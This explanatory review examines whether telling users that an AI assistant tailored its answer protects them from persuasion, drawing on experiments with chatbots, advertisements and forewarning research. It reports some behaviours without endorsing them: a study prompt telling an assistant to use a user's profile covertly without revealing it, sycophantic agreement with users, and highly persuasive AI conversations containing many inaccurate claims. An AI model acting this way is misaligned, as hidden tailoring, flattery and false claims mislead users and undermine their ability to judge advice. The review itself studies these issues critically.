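# Do disclosures of personalization protect users from tailored AI persuasion?

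## What is being disclosed, and what would count as protection?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini increasingly tailor their answers to each user, drawing on remembered conversations, stored profiles, linked email accounts and what the user has just typed. When an answer bears on a choice or an opinion, tailoring may also make it more persuasive. One proposed safeguard is disclosure, which means telling users that the assistant has tailored the answer to them, and perhaps which data it used. Researchers have studied whether such notices protect people, but mostly in related settings, such as advertisements and sponsored posts, and only recently in conversations with chatbots.

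*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), which announces a feature connecting Google's assistant to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, gives an ordinary example. Woodward, a Google vice president, was in line at a tire shop and asked Gemini for the tire size of the family's 2019 Honda minivan. Gemini also suggested one option for daily driving and another for all-weather conditions, with ratings and prices, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. If Gemini hadn't mentioned the trips, the all-weather tires might have looked just as sensible, and Woodward would have had no way of knowing that the photos had influenced the suggestion. The same mechanism would bear on a political opinion if an assistant drew on a user's remembered worry about rent when discussing a ballot measure.

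### Targeting and tailoring

Targeting means using data about people to choose who receives a message, whether or not the message itself changes. Tailoring, often called "personalization", means changing what a message says, or how it says it, to suit one recipient. Health researchers have long made this distinction. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) describes tailored messages as "communications individualized for their receivers", while *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* reserves "targeting" for messages aimed at subgroups with shared characteristics. The distinction is less clear in political campaigning, where "microtargeting", as *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes it, includes both finding a party's likely voters to mobilize them and promoting the policy that suits each voter, such as family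 aid for families and student benefits for students.

The difference between choosing an audience and tailoring a message matters when evidence from advertising is used to draw conclusions about assistants. An advertiser can gain just by showing a fixed advertisement to the people it already suits. Users come to an assistant with their own questions, so it can vary only its answers. Some experiments fall in between. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, drew on 1,552 existing Facebook advertisements and matched them to participants' scores on openness to experience, a personality trait. They selected advertisements to fit participants without rewriting any, which is roughly what an assistant does when it chooses which of several true facts to put first.

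### How an assistant tailors an answer

A language model generates its reply from the text in its context window. This text includes the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see. Tailoring depends largely on what else the text includes.

Assistants can use saved memory to personalize their replies. In *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed design for personalized assistants, the software searches a store of remembered facts for those relevant to the question, loads them into the context as a short list (the example user prefers code to prose and knows the programming library PyTorch), and adds an instruction to adapt the reply accordingly. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users seem to create few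 saved memories deliberately. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to remember something. They searched for trigger words such as "remember" and "save", so they will have missed requests worded differently, but the imbalance is large. About half of the entries held psychological information, such as a fear of failure in major career decisions.

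A developer can also supply a ready-made profile. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day Google DeepMind experiment with 992 people seeking relationship advice. For one group, the assistant's system prompt included a summary of each person's answers to a long intake questionnaire. The prompt instructed the assistant to use this information subtly and not to state directly that it had the survey. For example, it was to describe the library as a good, quiet spot to study without adding that it knew the user liked quiet places. The prompt in *PersonaVLM* (2026) contains the user's scores on five standard personality traits and an instruction to be reassuring toward people high in neuroticism. Leaving the profile unmentioned probably makes conversation smoother, but it also gives users no sign of tailoring that might lead them to discount the advice.

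An assistant can tailor its answers to views stated in the conversation without storing any data about the user. If a user writes that rent control has ruined their city and then asks what economists think of it, the complaint is in the model's context when it answers. Tailoring can then become sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is right.

Finally, an assistant may use traits it has inferred. Woodward warns that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there only because of a son. Users at least remember giving stated data, but they may not recognize either the source of an inference or its conclusion. A notice that named only "your photos" would not correct the mistake about golf.

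### Four kinds of disclosure

An identity disclosure tells people that the speaker is an AI or that an AI made the content. In a political persuasion experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) placed this banner above and below the chat: "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot."

A sponsorship disclosure is a notice that someone paid for the content or stands to gain from it. On social media, it can be as short as "This post is sponsored."

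A tailoring disclosure is a statement that someone selected or shaped a message for its recipient, with or without details of the data used. Carrella and colleagues placed a pop-up over matched advertisements. The pop-up began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you." An assistant's disclosure might read, "I suggested all-weather tires because your photos show long road trips."

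An intent disclosure reveals that the speaker is trying to persuade and what position it is arguing for. A second group in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the position the chatbot would argue for and the instructions it had received.

A person can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing whether it has searched their email. As far as Woodward's account shows, the tire recommendation had no sponsor and no assigned conclusion, so there was little to disclose about intent but a lot about tailoring. The reverse was true of the political chatbot, which argued an assigned position and had no information about its listeners beyond what they typed. A single notice can also combine several kinds of disclosure. European rules on political advertising, for example, require both the sponsor's name and the main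 targeting criteria.

### From notice to reaction

For a notice to change anything, a reader has to see it, understand it, keep it in mind while reading the answer, and then act on it. An experiment that reports only the end result cannot show which of these steps failed.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took unusual care to ensure that participants noticed the disclosure. Participants had to stay on the disclosure page for at least ten seconds, the banner remained in view throughout the chat, and 97.8% of those with the identity label recalled it afterward. Recall is an imperfect measure, however, since 29.5% of the people who had seen no label also remembered one. But 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew that their partner was an AI chatbot, so the label added almost no new information.

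Understanding is harder when the data feed a process that users cannot observe. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a virtual-reality experiment in which a chatbot received participants' heart rate and pupil size from the headset. One participant, who by then knew about the sensing, "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Whether users keep the notice in mind depends partly on where it appears. Carrella and colleagues' pop-up stayed on top of the advertisement until participants clicked it away, so it was presumably gone when they gave their ratings. The gap is longer when the notice is a consent screen that users saw months earlier.

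Acting on the notice may be the hardest step. Even if the tire customer knows about the photos and wants to correct for them, it is hard to tell by how much. The customer has never seen the answer a stranger would have received, and all-weather tires may well be right for a family that drives to Oklahoma. A customer can have persuasion knowledge, the psychologists' term for recognizing a message as an influence attempt and having beliefs about how such attempts work, and still not know how much to correct. Some people may even take the notice as a recommendation. Carrella and colleagues suggest that their participants could have read the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

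### A two-by-two test

A disclosure might make people warier of everything an assistant writes, or it might cancel the extra persuasion that comes from tailoring. Separating these effects takes four groups. Some people receive a generic message and others a tailored message on the same subject, and half of each set see a disclosure. Let G0 and T0 be the average attitude change from the generic and tailored messages without the disclosure, and G1 and T1 the same averages with it. The tailoring advantage is T0 − G0 without disclosure and T1 − G1 with it. The general discount is G0 − G1, the loss of persuasion that the disclosure causes even when the message is generic.

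Two invented cases, in points on an attitude scale, show how far apart these quantities can lie:

| | G0 | T0 | G1 | T1 | Advantage without disclosure | Advantage with disclosure | General discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Case B | 10 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In case A, the disclosure reduces the effect of both messages by five points, so a persuader who knows the audience keeps the full three-point advantage over one who does not. In case B, people respond to the tailored message just as they do to the generic one. Only case B is protection against tailoring. But the tailored message moves readers less in case A (8 points) than in case B (10 points), so anyone worried about all AI persuasion would prefer case A. A general discount also makes accurate advice less persuasive, however.

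The loss of advantage can be rearranged:

(T0 − G0) − (T1 − G1) = (T0 − T1) − (G0 − G1)

A disclosure therefore protects against tailoring to the extent that it weakens the tailored message more than the generic one. In case A both messages lose 5 points, so the protection is 0. In case B the tailored message loses 3 and the generic one loses none, so the protection is 3. Comparing losses in points can mislead, though. If a disclosure halved every effect, G1 would be 5 and T1 would be 6.5, and the tailored message's advantage would shrink from 3 to 1.5 even though readers had made no special allowance for tailoring. The tailored message would still be 30% stronger than the generic one. The choice of generic message also matters, because a badly chosen one inflates the tailored message's advantage even before any disclosure. *Tailored and targeted health communication* (2003) reports that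 untailored messages that happen to fit a person have effects similar to tailored ones.

Few studies include all four cells. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave everyone the same chatbot with no personal profile, so they can estimate a general discount (attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without a notice and 6.3 with the intent disclosure) but not the effect of disclosure on tailoring. Carrella and colleagues showed their pop-up only on matched advertisements, which leaves out G1, the generic message with a warning. This matters little in their case because the pop-up barely changed ratings of the matched advertisements, so the advantage of matching could have disappeared only if a warning had made generic advertisements more persuasive. If the pop-up had lowered those ratings, they could not have distinguished a general discount from protection.

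Filling the empty cell raises an ethical problem, because putting "this was tailored to you" on a generic message is a lie. Researchers can deceive participants and debrief them afterward, or use wording that is true of both messages, such as "this answer may draw on your profile", though this is a weaker notice. The comparison also needs more participants. With equal groups and equally noisy answers, measuring a difference between two differences as precisely as a single difference takes four times as many participants in total. If the difference between differences is half as large as the single difference, detecting it equally reliably takes sixteen times as many.

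### Ratings, attitudes and actions

Wei and colleagues tested all four combinations of personalization and disclosure, and their results show why the choice of outcome matters. Each of 24 participants had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the model received the participant's heart-rate and pupil data, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt. Halfway through the experiment, the experimenter announced the sensing. In one later conversation the announcement was false because the model received no signals. Other studies lack this condition, in which personalization is disclosed but does not occur.

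Before the announcement, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Afterward the gap was 0.33 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By that measure, disclosure looks much like case B. But across the whole session the adaptive chatbot moved people's attitudes 0.57 points further toward its position, and there was no evidence that this advantage changed after the announcement. Both interpretations are uncertain. The announcement always came at the midpoint, so fatigue or practice could have lowered the ratings, and with 24 participants the study could have detected only a large change in the attitude advantage. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions, so some of its advantage may come from a more assertive style.

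*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) argues that readers often treat the results of different tests as measures of one capability, persuasiveness. Perceived persuasiveness is a recipient's rating of how convincing a message is, and people can rate an argument highly without changing their minds. One of Wei's participants found the chatbot's points quite valid but kept a very strong opinion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that such ratings may overstate real influence. Carrella and colleagues, who relied on these ratings, defend them by citing a study in which anti-vaping advertisements that people rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Ratings therefore carry some information, but a disclosure could lower them merely by making people reluctant to admit that a machine had impressed them.

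What people report about their behavior can also differ from what they do. In the DeepMind experiment, Akbulut and colleagues found that users of the assistant with memory did not report opening up more than other users did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster over the five days.

The gap between attitudes and actions may matter most for AI assistants, because their users often ask about something they are about to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models argued for real petitions. In the second, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But a condition's effect on attitudes was only weakly correlated with its effect on signing, at 0.05 across fifteen conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across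 eight in the second. With so few conditions, the true correlation could still be moderate. The result for one strategy is more telling, since supplying information about the issue changed attitudes most and increased signing least. In exploratory analyses, attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Users whose stated views an assistant echoes are in the second group, so a study that measured only their attitudes could find almost no advantage from tailoring even if they went on to sign.

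## How much does tailoring add to an AI's power to persuade?

Unless people overcorrect, disclosing that a message is tailored can offset no more than the persuasive power that tailoring adds. For AI-written messages, estimates of that added power range from slightly negative to apparently very large, though the most precise estimate is small.

### Personalization in political conversations

That estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which has the same lead author as the petition experiments. In three experiments, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with an AI model that had been told which position to argue for,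 and then rated their agreement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 positions. They measured persuasion as the difference in final attitudes between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's prompt. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further) on earlier conversations that had proved persuasive. About half of those earlier conversations came with the same information plus nine more items, such as age, party and trust in AI. Finally, they built a reward model, a second model that scored 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In half of the conversations, the reward model also received the participant's data.

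The AI's persuasive effect was 8.5 points without personalization. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across all three methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), a gain of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

Other changes to the models added much more persuasion than personalization did. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible, a gain about five times that from personalization. Post-training, the training that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text, mattered even more in some cases. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.50 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. They also found that each additional checkable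 claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personalization helped about as much as making one or two more claims.

### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants argued a side chosen at random, and their opponent argued the other. In half of the debates, the opponent had six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 64%.

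But this comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and gives GPT-4 the data. The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The article originally reported that this difference was also statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Personalization may well have helped GPT-4, but with only 150 debates in each of these two groups, the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

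*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites the 81.2% figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive. Its own experiment personalizes the text in every condition except a neutral control, so it will not be able to test how much personalization adds.

Pooling studies does not yet help measure how much tailoring adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* covers seven studies with 17,422 participants and finds almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the seven, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, used personalization.

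### Compared with which message?

Estimates also depend heavily on what the tailored message competes against. Suppose that a campaign has two arguments for a ballot measure, one about cost and one about fairness, and that voters fall into two equal groups. These invented numbers show how far each argument moves each group:

| | Cost argument | Fairness argument |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 6 |
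| Group 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 8.5 | 7.5 |

A campaign that gives each group its better argument moves voters by 9.5 points on average. That is 1 point more than if everyone heard about cost, 2 more than if everyone heard about fairness, and 3 more than if each group heard the wrong argument. Any of these differences could be called a personalization effect, but a persuader who already has a good generic message, here the one about cost, gains only 1 point by tailoring.

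In general, the most that choosing among a set of messages can add is

average over people of (each person's best message) − (average effect of the best single message).

Tailoring adds nothing if the same message works best for everyone, even if some people are much easier to persuade than others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that tailoring adds little, and they take this as evidence that people differ only modestly in which political messages persuade them most.

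Two early studies of personality matching, both from 2024, made something close to the 3-point comparison. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write iPhone advertisements for opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Their 120 participants then marked which advertisement in each pair they found more effective. Extraverted people tended to prefer the one written for extraverts (a standardized coefficient of 0.40), and the results were similar for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people gave smaller coefficients for the same three traits, between 0.16 and 0.29. Neither experiment included a generic advertisement, so people might have preferred the matched one partly because they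 disliked the mismatched one.

Matz and colleagues included an early test of disclosure in the repeat. They told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither notice detectably changed the effect of matching. However, the second notice did not identify which advertisement matched the reader's personality. With about 157 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate change.

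In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked participants to rate how persuasive ten real political advertisements were on a scale from 1 to 5. The advertisements came from the same Facebook collection that Carrella and colleagues later used. The researchers compared the ratings with the mismatch between each participant's openness to experience and the openness the advertisement appealed to. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered ratings by 0.07 to 0.08. When ChatGPT rewrote advertisements for people high or low in openness, the drop was 0.03. With GPT-3, the drop was 0.01 and not statistically significant.

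Simchon and colleagues argue that even small effects can matter at scale. They calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But in their simulation, they count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale, which is a much weaker outcome than a changed vote. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, replotted the data and showed that ratings varied far more between advertisements, and between people, than with the quality of the match. Neither of those larger differences is a reason to tailor, because a campaign can show everyone the better advertisement, and people who rate generously do so for every advertisement.

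Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested short messages that GPT-4 wrote on four political issues using the reader's true attributes, false attributes or none. Generic messages shifted attitudes by 6.20 points, messages for the true profile by 4.83 and messages for a false profile by 3.12. Neither the generic nor the false-profile messages differed significantly from the correctly tailored ones, so the results do not show that tailoring helped or hurt. Without the generic group, the experiment could have given the misleading impression that personalization made the messages more persuasive.

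*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used the same three groups in experiments on charitable giving. Participants saw six fundraising posts, half by GPT-4.5 and half by human writers, and divided a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. Tailored posts reflected the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, while falsely tailored posts addressed someone with a different profile. In the first experiment (658 people), tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts did worse. In the second (642 people), tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, about a quarter of a cent more than generic posts, which received 11.1%. Falsely tailored posts received 11.0%.

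That second result combines AI and human posts. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same in both experiments, but the second used new human writers, laypeople writing for readers like themselves, who may account for some of the gain. Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human posts in how much tailoring helped, but their sample was too small to rule one out. Readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and its falsely tailored posts less so (4.55). This suggests that an assistant may lose more persuasiveness from a wrong inference about the user than it gains from a correct one.

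Another difficulty is that when a study compares different readers of the same message, their ratings may differ for reasons other than tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people high in openness rated an AI-written phone advertisement aimed at that trait 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. The tailoring may have worked, or open people may like phone advertisements more. Matching showed no benefit for advertisements aimed at neuroticism, which matched readers rated slightly lower than other people did. In a second experiment, with 800 people and newer models, the researchers used general techniques such as expert endorsement instead of targeting personality. Participants preferred the AI advertisements to human ones 59.1% to 40.9%. The researchers did not compare these with tailored advertisements, but the result fits the finding from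 political conversations that AI can be very persuasive without a profile of the person.

### What the model knows, and when it learns it

Most of these experiments gave the model little information about each person. A model given only someone's age, sex and party has to infer what such people care about, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have done this badly or relied on stereotypes. Giving it more attributes, up to nine, did not reliably help. An assistant's memory can be much more specific. The physiological signals that Wei and colleagues used also differ from these profiles because they can change during the conversation. None of the political experiments gave a model months of conversations or a user's email, so their estimates may be too low for assistants that have such data.

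The newest models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues date from the spring of 2025, and later models may also use the same information better. When critics warned against reading too much into the earlier null result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed and repeated that they expected other experiments to find an advantage. The later and much larger study did find one, but it was under half a point.

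Even a model without a profile can tailor its replies to what the participant types. If a participant objects to the cost of a new rail line, both models can respond to the objection, but the personalized one has that information earlier. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of extra information, mostly provided in advance, and exclude any benefit from tailoring during the chat.

The size of that benefit is unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved attitudes 2.94 and 3.60 points further than single 200-word messages by the same models. Some of this difference may come from adapting to the participant, but a conversation also takes longer and has room for more facts. Telling the model to draw out the participant's views before arguing, or to appeal to the participant's moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to persuade,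 although both strategies depend on adapting to the participant. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared customized messages and interactive exchanges with a generic message and found neither clearly more persuasive.

Differences in format may also explain why the debate experiment points to a larger effect. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. At that length, a model cannot win by listing many facts, so choosing the right argument for the listener may matter more. The participants had also just argued for a side, and in every condition except the one with personalized GPT-4, their opinions tended to move toward that side. These explanations are speculative, and the confidence interval is so wide that the studies may not actually disagree.

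### Advice over five days

Nearly all of these experiments gave the persuader a fixed goal, such as winning support for a policy or raising money for a charity. But people usually ask an assistant for advice, and a profile can then change what the assistant recommends. In Woodward's example, family photos led Gemini to suggest a different kind of tire. This is a different sort of influence from finding a better argument for a tire it had already chosen.

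The relationship-advice experiment by Akbulut and colleagues is closer to this situation. One group used an assistant that had the questionnaire summary, another used one that remembered earlier sessions, and a third used one that had neither. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the assistant and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalization made no detectable difference to any of these trends. Average closeness was 4.22 with the questionnaire, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without personalization. Participants noticed the personalization, since they rated both personalized assistants as much more tailored to them than the ordinary one. Every group had an assistant, so some of the change over time may reflect growing familiarity with the study, but that would apply equally to all three groups.

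After the first session, both personalized groups reported lower uptake of the advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But on the first day, the memory group's assistant had no information about users from earlier sessions, only instructions on how to personalize, so the wording of those instructions may have caused the drop. Uptake then rose in all groups, and faster in the questionnaire group than in the control group.

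In a task after the last session, people who had used the assistant with memory also accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones. This is only a hint of greater influence, because the result was exploratory and one of many comparisons.

### What a disclosure could remove

Based on figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, a personalized conversation moves attitudes by about 8.93 points, of which 0.43 come from personalization. A disclosure that removed all of the personalization effect would leave 8.5 points, or 95% of the total. Reducing the effect of the whole conversation by 5% would protect people from about as much persuasion.

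If the corrected estimate from the GPT-4 debates were exactly right, disclosure could protect users more, because removing tailoring's advantage would lower the odds of agreeing more with GPT-4 by about a third. Even a small advantage from tailoring can be valuable to a campaign that reaches millions of people, but that reach also multiplies the 8.5 points that don't come from tailoring.

Persuasion that doesn't depend on tailoring can still be harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most effective techniques they tested would shift attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, 30% of the AI's claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16% across all conditions. A notice that an answer drew on the user's profile would not alert anyone to a false statistic that the model would have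 given every user.

The small size of the tailoring advantage also makes it hard to test whether a disclosure reduces it. The confidence interval around the 0.43 points implies a standard error of about 0.11. Measuring a disclosure's effect requires comparing the advantage with and without the disclosure, which roughly doubles the standard error, to about 0.21, for the same number of participants. An experiment of this size, with tens of thousands of conversations, would therefore have only about an even chance of detecting a disclosure that removed the advantage completely.

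## Why would knowing about tailoring change a person's response?

A disclosure could reduce tailoring's advantage or increase it, depending on what readers do with the information, and psychological theories disagree about which to expect. Albarracín and Karan (2022) point out in *Resistance to Persuasion* that people resist persuasion for the same reasons they accept it, such as wanting to be accurate. Someone who wants accurate advice about tires could take the disclosure "I used your photos" as a reason to doubt the recommendation or to trust it.

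### Recognizing a tactic

Research on advertising labels relies heavily on a theory Friestad and Wright (1994) introduced in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. They treat the audience as active, with its own goals. *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, by Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, summarizes the three kinds of knowledge people bring to a persuasion attempt. Topic knowledge is about the subject, such as how long tires last. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, such as whether the company behind an assistant earns a commission on tires. Persuasion knowledge is about how influence works, including whether a tactic is fair.

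When people start to see something a persuader does as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. A car dealer's question about your children sounds friendly until you realize that the dealer will use your answer to choose which car to pitch. Friestad and Wright called this the change-of-meaning principle. It can apply even to surveys. Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, and consumer researchers found that teaching people about this effect weakened it.

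When an answer is tailored, a change of meaning could protect the user rather than just make them more skeptical overall. If the tire customer comes to see the mention of Oklahoma as a sales technique, the road-trip argument, which a generic answer wouldn't include, becomes less persuasive, while the price comparison stays as persuasive as before. But this works only if the customer can tell which parts of the answer came from the photos. Otherwise, they may become suspicious of everything the assistant wrote.

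People who recognize a tactic don't necessarily resist it. They also want to judge the product and the persuader accurately, and to understand persuasion better, according to *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*. A customer who decides that holiday photos are a sensible basis for tire advice may trust the assistant more. Consumer researchers have found that recognizing a credible tactic can make a message more believable.

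Recognition also takes some effort. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how easily those motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. Someone busy comparing tires may have little to spare. In *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising*, Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016) reviewed 21 studies of sponsored content. They found that people who noticed a disclosure tended to recognize the advertising, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they then judged it more critically or liked the brand less.

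This makes the persuasion knowledge model hard to refute. Unless researchers first find out whether people consider the tactic fair, the model is compatible with disclosure raising trust, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

### Warnings and counterarguments

Research on forewarning leads to a firmer prediction. In a typical experiment, researchers warn people that they are about to receive a message opposing their views, then deliver it. Warned people are thought to resist because they think of reasons for their own position and look for flaws in the message. They can start before the message arrives if the warning gives its topic and position, but they have to wait for the message if the warning reveals only an intent to persuade.

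*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of these experiments. Across 17 comparisons, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who received the message without a warning. Resistance was similar across types of warning, at 0.45 standard deviations for warnings of intent alone, 0.42 for warnings of topic and position, and 0.39 for warnings of all three. But warned people were still partly persuaded. In seven comparisons, people who received both the warning and the message were 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither.

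These experiments did not compare tailored and generic messages, so they estimate only a general discount.

The resistance does seem to come from thinking about the issue. In three experiments, the warning had no detectable effect when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message. In six experiments, including two of those three, researchers varied how much the topic mattered to participants, for example by telling students that their university would introduce new exams either immediately or years later. Warnings produced strong resistance when the topic mattered more (0.92 standard deviations) and almost none when it mattered less (0.01). In three experiments on topics that mattered to participants, such as a proposal to limit teenage driving presented to high school students, a delay of 2 to 10 minutes gave people more time to think and increased resistance by 0.34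 standard deviations. The experiments were small and their results varied widely, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

A tailoring disclosure lacks much of what makes these warnings work. A user who asks about rent control already knows the topic, and "this answer draws on your profile" doesn't reveal which side the answer will take or whether it aims to persuade. In three experiments, warnings that gave only a topic had no detectable effect, although the researchers measured attitudes before any message arrived. An assistant's disclosure also usually appears with the answer, so the user has no time to prepare. If the answer supports what the user already believes, the user has little reason to argue with it. Forewarning research therefore suggests that a tailoring disclosure alone will have a weak effect, and that also disclosing an intent to persuade would strengthen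 it.

The measured effect of a warning also depends on when people are asked for their opinions. When researchers asked after the warning but before the message, people had on average moved 0.37 standard deviations toward the position they were about to hear. The shift was larger when they expected to hear from an expert, and it disappeared if the researchers canceled the message. Wood and Quinn suggest that people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. An experiment that measured opinions between a disclosure and the AI's answer could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

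### Reactance

Brehm's reactance theory, from 1966, explains resistance differently. People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to think or choose as they like may reject the message to reassert that freedom. They can do this without considering the arguments, so distracting them should make little difference. The theory also predicts that warnings of an intent to persuade will provoke the most resistance.

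The meta-analysis supports neither prediction, since distraction removed the effect of warnings, and warnings of persuasive intent worked no better than other warnings. There is some evidence that warnings produce the feeling. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, people warned of persuasive intent were more concerned about having their opinions manipulated, at least before the message arrived. Wood and Quinn leave the question open because few of the experiments measured what people felt.

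Whether a tailoring disclosure provokes reactance would depend on what it reveals. "Your photos show long road trips" doesn't threaten a user's freedom, but "I chose this argument because people like you find it hard to resist" might. Some users may also object to an assistant looking through their photos. In either case, they would be annoyed with the assistant rather than with one argument, so they would probably discount its generic answers too. Strong reactance could even push them away from good advice.

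### Why a disclosure might do nothing, or help the persuader

"Made for you" is a common selling point, and people may take a tailoring disclosure as a cue that the message is relevant to them. They might then read it more carefully or assume that its advice fits. An advertisement that a company chose based on someone's behavior can even affect how that person sees themselves. Carrella and colleagues also treated disclosure as a cue of relevance when they suggested that their pop-up confirmed the advertisement's fit.

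The clearest test would put the notice on a generic message, where only the notice could explain a gain in persuasion. Carrella and colleagues didn't include that condition, so they can't distinguish people who took their pop-up as a recommendation from people who ignored it.

They also compare their result to the continued-influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from false information even after they accept a correction. Explicit warnings about misinformation reduce this reliance but don't eliminate it. Fiction readers can also pick up false claims that contradict known facts, and warning them about errors in the story helps only a little. A tire customer who has already pictured the family driving to Oklahoma in the snow might find that image just as hard to disregard.

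However, the comparison with misinformation is loose, because a correction tells people that a claim is false, and a tailored argument may be entirely true. People who still rely on a true argument after learning that it was tailored are not necessarily making a mistake.

### What a rational reader would do

How much a reader *should* discount a tailored message depends on how the persuader chose it. Suppose that a tire is equally likely to be good or poor, and that each reviewer independently likes it with a probability of 70% if it is good and 30% if it is poor. An assistant shows the user one favorable review. If the assistant picked that review at random, the probability that the tire is good rises from 50% to 70%. But if it searched through *n* reviews for a favorable one, the probability is

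(1 − 0.3ⁿ) / [(1 − 0.3ⁿ) + (1 − 0.7ⁿ)]

Here 1 − 0.3ⁿ is the chance that a good tire has at least one favorable review among the *n*, and 1 − 0.7ⁿ is the same chance for a poor tire. With three reviews to choose from, the probability that the tire is good is 60%. With ten, it is 51%, so the review is almost no evidence that the tire is good.

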